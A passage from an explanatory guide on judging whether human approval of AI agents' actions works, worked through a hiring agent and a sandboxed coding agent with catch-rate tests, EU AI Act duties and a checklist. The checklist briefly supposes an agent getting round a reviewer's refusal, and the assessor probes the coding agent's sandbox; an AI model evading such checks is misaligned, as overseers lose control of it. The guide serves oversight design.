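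The catch rate an organisation needs depends on the number of proposals in a year, the share that are wrong, the average loss from a wrong one and the yearly loss it can accept. Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 payments a year, one in 500 is wrong, and each wrong payment loses €50,000. The four wrong payments would lose €200,000 in total. If the company can accept a loss of €20,000, it needs to catch 90% of them. Even if the catch rates in Anthropic's test applied to payments, the classifier alone (89%) and the classifier and people together (89.6%) would fall just short. If the company instead caps the agent's payments at €5,000, four wrong ones lose at most €20,000, which it can accept without any reviewer. An employee then has to make the larger payments.

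The formula uses averages, so it is a bad guide where a single loss could ruin the company. It also depends heavily on A, which a company can set for its own money. But the company should not decide alone how many tenants may live with a leak. When other people bear the harm, they, or a body that answers to them, should have a say in how much is acceptable.

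## A worked assessment of two agents

Suppose a supermarket chain uses one agent to sort job applications and another to write code. The company and its figures are invented, but an assessor could follow the same steps in a real organisation. Both agents use the same kind of approval prompt, with yes and no buttons, and people miss most of both agents' mistakes.

### The hiring agent's legal position

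The hiring agent reads each application, writes a summary and recommends an interview or a rejection. It makes 1,200 recommendations in a typical week, 480 for an interview and 720 for a rejection. Two reviewers, each with ten hours a week for the task, approve or refuse every recommendation. When a reviewer approves a rejection, the agent emails the applicant straight away.

This agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act. Point 4(a) of the Act's list, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, including those meant to "analyse and filter job applications". The reviewers' power to refuse does not change this. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, treats a ranking tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. The exemption for narrow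 or preparatory tasks does not apply because an agent that evaluates applicants automatically is profiling them, and under Article 6(3), as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027. The chain will have to provide competent reviewers with authority and support, monitor the agent, keep its logs and tell applicants that it uses one. Rejected applicants will also be able to ask for the main factors behind the decision, according to Future of Life Institute's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses*. If the reviewer saw only the agent's summary, the chain can give applicants little beyond the agent's own account.

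Data protection authorities may ask about the reviewers sooner. The EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, announced in November 2026 that it had chosen a topic for joint enforcement in 2027. CNIL's *Actualité du CEPD* gives the topic as recruitment through AI. *Automated Recruitment*, an article by the software vendor Privacy Track, says the enforcement will cover the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. It advises employers to check how often reviewers depart from a recommendation and whether they have time to. The authorities have not yet published a questionnaire, so the chain should collect this evidence now.

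### What the checks find in the hiring case

The first check is to describe the configuration. The personnel director set the target of answering every applicant within a week, and the vendor designed the reviewers' screen. The reviewers can change neither, so the record should not name only them when a rejection turns out to be wrong.

The reviewers have twenty hours for 1,200 cases, or one minute per case. An experienced recruiter needs six minutes to read a file properly, so the reviewers have time to read only 200 cases properly, or one in six.

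The chain then plants 50 errors over five weeks. Each is a fictitious, well-qualified applicant whom the agent appears to reject. They make up about one case in 120. The reviewers catch 9 of the 50, or 18%.

A different set of 50 errors might have given a somewhat different result. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, uses two formulas:

centre = (c + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

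margin = z ÷ (1 + z²/n) × √(c(1 − c)/n + z²/4n²)

The measured catch rate c is 0.18, the number of planted errors n is 50, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The centre is then 0.203 and the margin 0.105, so the Wilson interval runs from about 10% to 31%. The simpler method of adding and subtracting a margin around 18% gives 7% to 29%, which is close enough here, but it fails when reviewers catch nothing. It then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 50 cases are enough to be certain the catch rate is zero. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 50 goes up to 7%.

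Even 31% would be a poor result. The interval also accounts only for sampling error. If the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, the catch rate for real errors could be lower than 10%.

To estimate the harm, the chain has specialists reread 300 of the agent's proposed rejections, and they find that 20 are wrong. At that rate, 48 of the 720 rejections in a typical week are wrong. The reviewers stop about 9 of them, so 39 qualified people lose their chance of an interview (48 × 0.82). The interval for the catch rate gives a range of 33 to 43 people.

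The reviewers see only the agent's summaries, not the files, so the 17% figure doesn't mean that they read one file in six and skip the others. To find out whether time is the main problem, the chain repeats the test with six minutes per summary. The reviewers catch 11 of 50, which is no clear improvement. If the agent has overlooked a year of shop work on the second page of a CV, its summary will leave that year out however long the reviewer spends on it.

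Another fault, under the authority check, is that approving takes one click but each refusal needs a written reason, which takes about three minutes. One refusal therefore takes as long as the time available for three cases, and correcting all 48 wrong rejections would take nearly two and a half of the 20 hours. The EDPS describes a more severe case of this problem in Polish job centres, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories from 2014 to 2019. Staff were formally allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above.

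The EDPS also lists four conditions for effective oversight, taken from Sterz and colleagues (2024). Operators need a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override and suitable intentions. The chain's reviewers clearly have a means of intervening, a working button, but they lack the relevant information. The written reasons weaken their freedom to override, and nobody has checked their intentions.

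The lesson from the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado applies here. The crew's identification check relied on the same missing signal as the software, much as the chain's reviewers check a recommendation against a summary by the same agent. Unlike the crew, the personnel department faces no emergency, and the director can change the one-week target whenever he likes.

Once Article 26 applies, an 18% catch rate in the test could well oblige the chain to suspend the agent and report the risk. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against testing, but without a test the chain would struggle to show that its oversight is effective.

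### What to change, and the new result

The rule for choosing a remedy is to consider rights first. Applicants may have a right to have a person decide their case, so the chain can't simply replace the reviewers with a classifier.

It could use the existing 20 hours to read 200 of the 720 proposed rejections properly. If reviewers caught 80% of the errors in those files, they would stop about 22% of all wrong rejections, hardly more than now. The other 520 applicants would get no human review. The EDPS also objects that sampling can leave errors and biases unnoticed in the cases that nobody selects. It suggests checking more of the cases in which the system is least certain. That would help if the agent were less confident when it was wrong, but an agent that overlooked a page of a CV may still give its result a high confidence score.

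The chain decides on four changes:

1. Applicants whom the agent recommends go straight to an interview, where a manager has the full file. A wrong invitation costs half an hour, provided that the chain adds interview slots and does not turn someone else away.
2. Reviewers read the original application and record their own decision, with one line of reasons, before they see the agent's recommendation. Agreeing and disagreeing then take the same effort.
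3. They read all 720 proposed rejections, mixed with 80 randomly chosen invitations. Without the 80, they would know that the agent had rejected everyone in front of them.
4. Eight reviewers work ten hours a week each, and their training includes real mistakes by the agent. The EDPS cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias.

The chain tries this for five weeks with 50 new planted errors of similar difficulty.

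| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases for review each week | 1,200 | 800 |
| Reviewers' hours each week | 20 | 80 |
| Time per case | 60 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Planted errors caught | 9 of 50 (18%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| 95% interval for the catch rate | 10% to 31% | 67% to 89% |
| Wrong rejections that get through each week | 39 (33 to 43) | 10 (5 to 16) |

The intervals are far apart, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test doesn't show which change helped most, but access to the applications probably mattered a good deal, since extra time with the summaries had achieved little.

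The improvement takes 60 hours of review a week. Reviewers also reversed 2 of 50 correct rejections in the trial. At that rate, they would send about 65 more people a week to interview, 38 who should have been invited and 27 who should not.

Ten wrong rejections a week are still about 500 a year. The chain can offer a second reading in each rejection email, but if only 5% of people ask for one, as Cigna expected of its patients, this will help one wrongly rejected applicant about every two weeks. A second reviewer for every proposed rejection would do more. The EDPS distinguishes reviewers who work in sequence from reviewers who judge the same case in parallel, without knowing each other's decision. If two parallel reviewers each caught 80% of the wrong rejections and their mistakes were independent, only about two a week would remain. The second review would take another 72 hours and would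 also send more unsuitable applicants to an interview.

Before choosing, the chain should find out how many qualified people its recruiters turn away when they work without the agent. If they turn away 10 or more, the new arrangement is at least no worse for applicants. If they turn away 3, using the agent harms applicants to save the chain money. A chain that will not pay for the 60 hours should stop the agent from recommending rejections. It could still use software to arrange interviews or confirm professional qualifications, which the European Commission gives as examples of exempt tasks.

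### The coding agent

The chain's five developers use the second agent on the software that orders stock for its shops. The agent works in a sandbox with a copy of the code and made-up data, and has no access to the live system. Version control keeps every earlier state of the code, and a developer reviews each new version before release.

The assessor needs to test these protections. From inside the sandbox, she tries to reach the live database, send an email and upload a file to the internet, and fails each time. She also checks that the agent can't rewrite the version history, because the developers couldn't undo its mistakes if it deleted the old versions.

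The agent asks for 1,200 approvals a week, and the developers spend nine seconds on each, or three hours in total. To keep the comparison simple, suppose that, as in the hiring case, 48 of the actions are wrong and the developers catch 9 of 50 planted errors. At that rate, about 39 wrong actions go ahead every week. In 34 of these cases, a test fails or a developer notices the damage the same day and restores the earlier version, which takes about ten minutes. The other five leave faults in the code that nobody notices before the release review.

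There are no concerns under the authority check, because developers can refuse with one click and a refusal affects no target. They can also open any file in the project, although they rarely do so in the nine seconds they take.

Without the prompts, all 48 wrong actions would go ahead. Developers would undo 42, and the other six would reach the release review. The eight additional repairs would take an hour and 20 minutes a week, while answering the prompts takes three hours. The prompts inside the sandbox should therefore be dropped and those three hours spent on the release review.

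That review deserves the attention because it is the last check before the code affects a shop. In a test, the reviewer catches 20 of 40 planted faults, and with the additional three hours she catches 30 of 40.

| | With prompts | Without prompts, longer release review |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that reach the release review each week | 5 | 6 |
| Share that the review catches | 50% | 75% |
| Faults released each week | 2.5 | 1.5 |

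The distinction between correct and reliable software applies here as it does to weapons. A program can pass every test in the sandbox and still order 400 crates of strawberries for a shop that is closed for repairs, because nobody put closed shops in the made-up data. The release reviewer should therefore check the new version against real past orders instead of rereading the agent's test report.

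In Hawley's account of the Navy jet, an order meant only to prepare the launchers fired a missile. A developer's normally harmless click could likewise do more than intended if a colleague had given the agent a password for the live database to speed up a repair. The chain should include a technical block on such access and require the whole assessment to be repeated before anyone grants it.

Writing code is not on the high-risk list, so Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to this agent. The chain must still support its developers' AI literacy under Article 4, but the amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not require it to guarantee any particular level.

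### Why the same prompt matters in one case and not the other

Before the changes, the two prompts performed identically. What followed a wrong yes was different:

| | Hiring agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals approved each week | 39 | 39 |
| Who bears the harm | Applicants | Mostly the developers |
| Who notices | Usually nobody | A test or a developer, in 34 cases |
| How to repair it | Reopen the application before someone else gets the job | Restore the earlier version in ten minutes |
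| What checks come afterwards | None | The release review |

An assessor who knew only the catch rate would rate both arrangements equally poorly. The hiring prompt is a serious weakness because nothing else can stop the agent's mistake from affecting the applicant. The coding chain can do without its prompt, and removing it would save time.

This depends on the task as well as the agent. If the developers use the coding agent to change the hiring agent's filters, a fault that gets past the release review could affect 1,200 applicants a week. The chain should then plant errors in that review too, such as a filter that counts parental leave as missing experience.

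### One-page checklist

Fill in one copy for each kind of action the agent can take.

| Check | Write down | Do not rely on the approval if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rights | Who can demand a person's decision or contest the result | Nobody has the time and authority to give them one |
| 2. Configuration | Who set the goal, defaults, tempo and screen, by name | Only the approver's name appears |
| 3. Limits | What the agent can reach, and the largest loss from one action | It can reach something the task does not need |
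| 4. Undoing | Who can reverse the action, how fast, and who will notice | The harm reaches other people first |
| 5. Time | Review hours × 3,600 ÷ decisions, beside the time a proper review takes | The first figure is smaller |
| 6. Catch rate | Planted errors caught, the interval and the false alarms | You have no test, or people miss most errors |
| 7. Evidence | What the approver sees that does not come from the agent | There is nothing, or nobody opens it |
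| 8. Authority | Time, signatures and consequences for a yes and for a no | A no costs more, or the agent gets round it |
| 9. Remaining harm | Proposals × share wrong × share missed, plus the actions nobody reviews | The people affected would not accept the result |
| 10. Alternatives | The same figures for an automated check, tighter limits and no agent | One of them does better and respects the rights in check 1 |
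| 11. Expiry | Date of the next test, and the changes that require an earlier one | The model, permissions, workload or reviewers have changed since the last test |
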